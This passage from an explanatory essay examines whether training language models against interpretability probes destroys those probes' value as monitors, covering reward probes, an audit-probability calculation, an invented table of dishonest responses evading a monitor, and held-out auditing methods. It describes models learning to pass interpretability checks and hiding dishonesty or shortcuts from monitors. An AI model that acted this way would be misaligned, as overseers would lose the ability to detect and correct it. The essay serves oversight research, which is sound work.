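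The reward held up largely because the reward probe reads activations from the frozen copy. Changing the trained model's weights can't directly change those activations, so the model can only get a better score by writing different text, as with an ordinary reward model. This protects the probe, but the probe never reads the internals of the model being trained. A motive that leaves no trace in the text would probably not affect the reward.

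Goodfire also emphasises that a probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is weak evidence about the effects of training pressure, because Prasad and colleagues note that they never trained the model for or against the detection probes. The reward probes provide a better test. They were about equally good for picking the best of 32 corrections whether run on the original model or the trained one, though Prasad and colleagues caution that more training might change this.

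The experiment doesn't test the choice among features in the pirate example either, because it uses probes as rewards. But it shows that one careful use of internal signals can improve a model without obviously damaging the probes.

Interpretability can also reveal faults in the training data, which developers can then fix without putting a probe in the training loss. Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes its models' training data, describes how Goodfire investigated why training had made an Ai2 model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Part of the cause was a set of examples in which the preferred response complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire then tested targeted changes meant to fix this while keeping the model's other improvements.

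### Whether to spend the test

Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 for more research on training with model internals, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees. He reasons that all training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to rule it out for internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model's good behaviour should not depend on knowing that someone is watching.

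Nanda wants experiments to show which of these methods damage interpretability and by how much. He doesn't claim that developers should use them on the most advanced models yet. He was more worried about probes that developers keep retraining, since these might push a model towards representations that no simple probe can read. The later experiments with retrained probes did not find this effect, at least on small models and with short training.

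Critics answer that interpretability is more valuable as an independent test. Developers can already train on behaviour, but they have few other ways to check the results. If a model learns to pass interpretability checks, a clean audit is only weak evidence that the training worked. Some critics also worry that Goodfire has a commercial reason to help leading AI companies use these methods before anyone knows the risks. Nanda thinks the engineering would be too troublesome for companies to adopt the methods soon, but others think a few days' work would be enough.

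A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a company trains models until one passes an audit. Each new model has a probability c of being misaligned and caught, and a probability u of being misaligned and missed. The model that finally passes is misaligned with probability

u / (1 − c)

If using the audit's tools in training makes the audit useless, doing so is worthwhile only when it brings the probability of misalignment below u/(1 − c).

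Suppose 40% of models are misaligned without the new training. If the audit catches three-quarters of them, then c = 0.3 and u = 0.1, and a model that passes has a 14% chance of being misaligned. To justify giving up this audit, the new training would have to cut misalignment from 40% to below 14%. If the audit catches only 15% of the misaligned models, then c = 0.06 and u = 0.34, and the training would only have to cut misalignment to below 36%.

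This supports part of each position. Nanda doubts that present tools are reliable enough to serve as a test, and if he is right, researchers lose little by experimenting with them. But the critics' case will get stronger as the tools improve. The calculation assumes that training destroys the audit completely and that each attempt is independent. If a different method of reading the model still works after training, the company can get some of both benefits.

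### What a fair test would measure

A fair test has to measure the behaviour separately from the signal used in training. It should also look at the bad behaviour that remains, because an average can hide a serious loss. Here is an invented example:

| Per 100 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 40 | 10 |
| Dishonest and caught by the monitor | 36 | 2 |
| Dishonest and missed | 4 | 8 |

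Dishonesty has fallen by three-quarters, but twice as many dishonest responses now go undetected. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the monitor's users would have acted on its warnings. In Google's run, the corresponding figure, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention, rose while the most visible figure improved.

The test also needs a comparison with ordinary training that changes the behaviour by a similar amount. Otherwise researchers may blame the probe for damage that any training would have caused, as Wehner and Fritz's text classifier suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result from testing whether language models represent who wrote a text. In four of six model families, probes at the last position before the answer performed worse after ordinary post-training on at least one set of texts. The performance of probes that read the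 activations at the text itself changed little. A monitor can therefore fail at one position while the information is still available at another, so researchers should read more than one.

Retraining the probes is a useful minimum check. If the new probes work, that kind of probe can still read the property, and the monitor only needs an update. But a new linear probe is similar to the old one, and both may miss the same things. Goodfire suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for the final test. It acknowledges that most current tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent they can be of one another.

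A natural language autoencoder could serve as a held-out method. Researchers would plant a known motive in a model, train one copy with probes and another without, and fit an autoencoder to each finished copy. They would then compare how often an auditor using the autoencoder discovers the motive in each. They would need to repeat this with longer training, since a probe that still works after 300 steps may not work after 30,000.

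Developers would also have to limit how often they use the held-out tool's results. If they try one training method after another until the tool finds nothing, they are selecting models that pass it, and so optimizing against it even though its scores never enter the loss.
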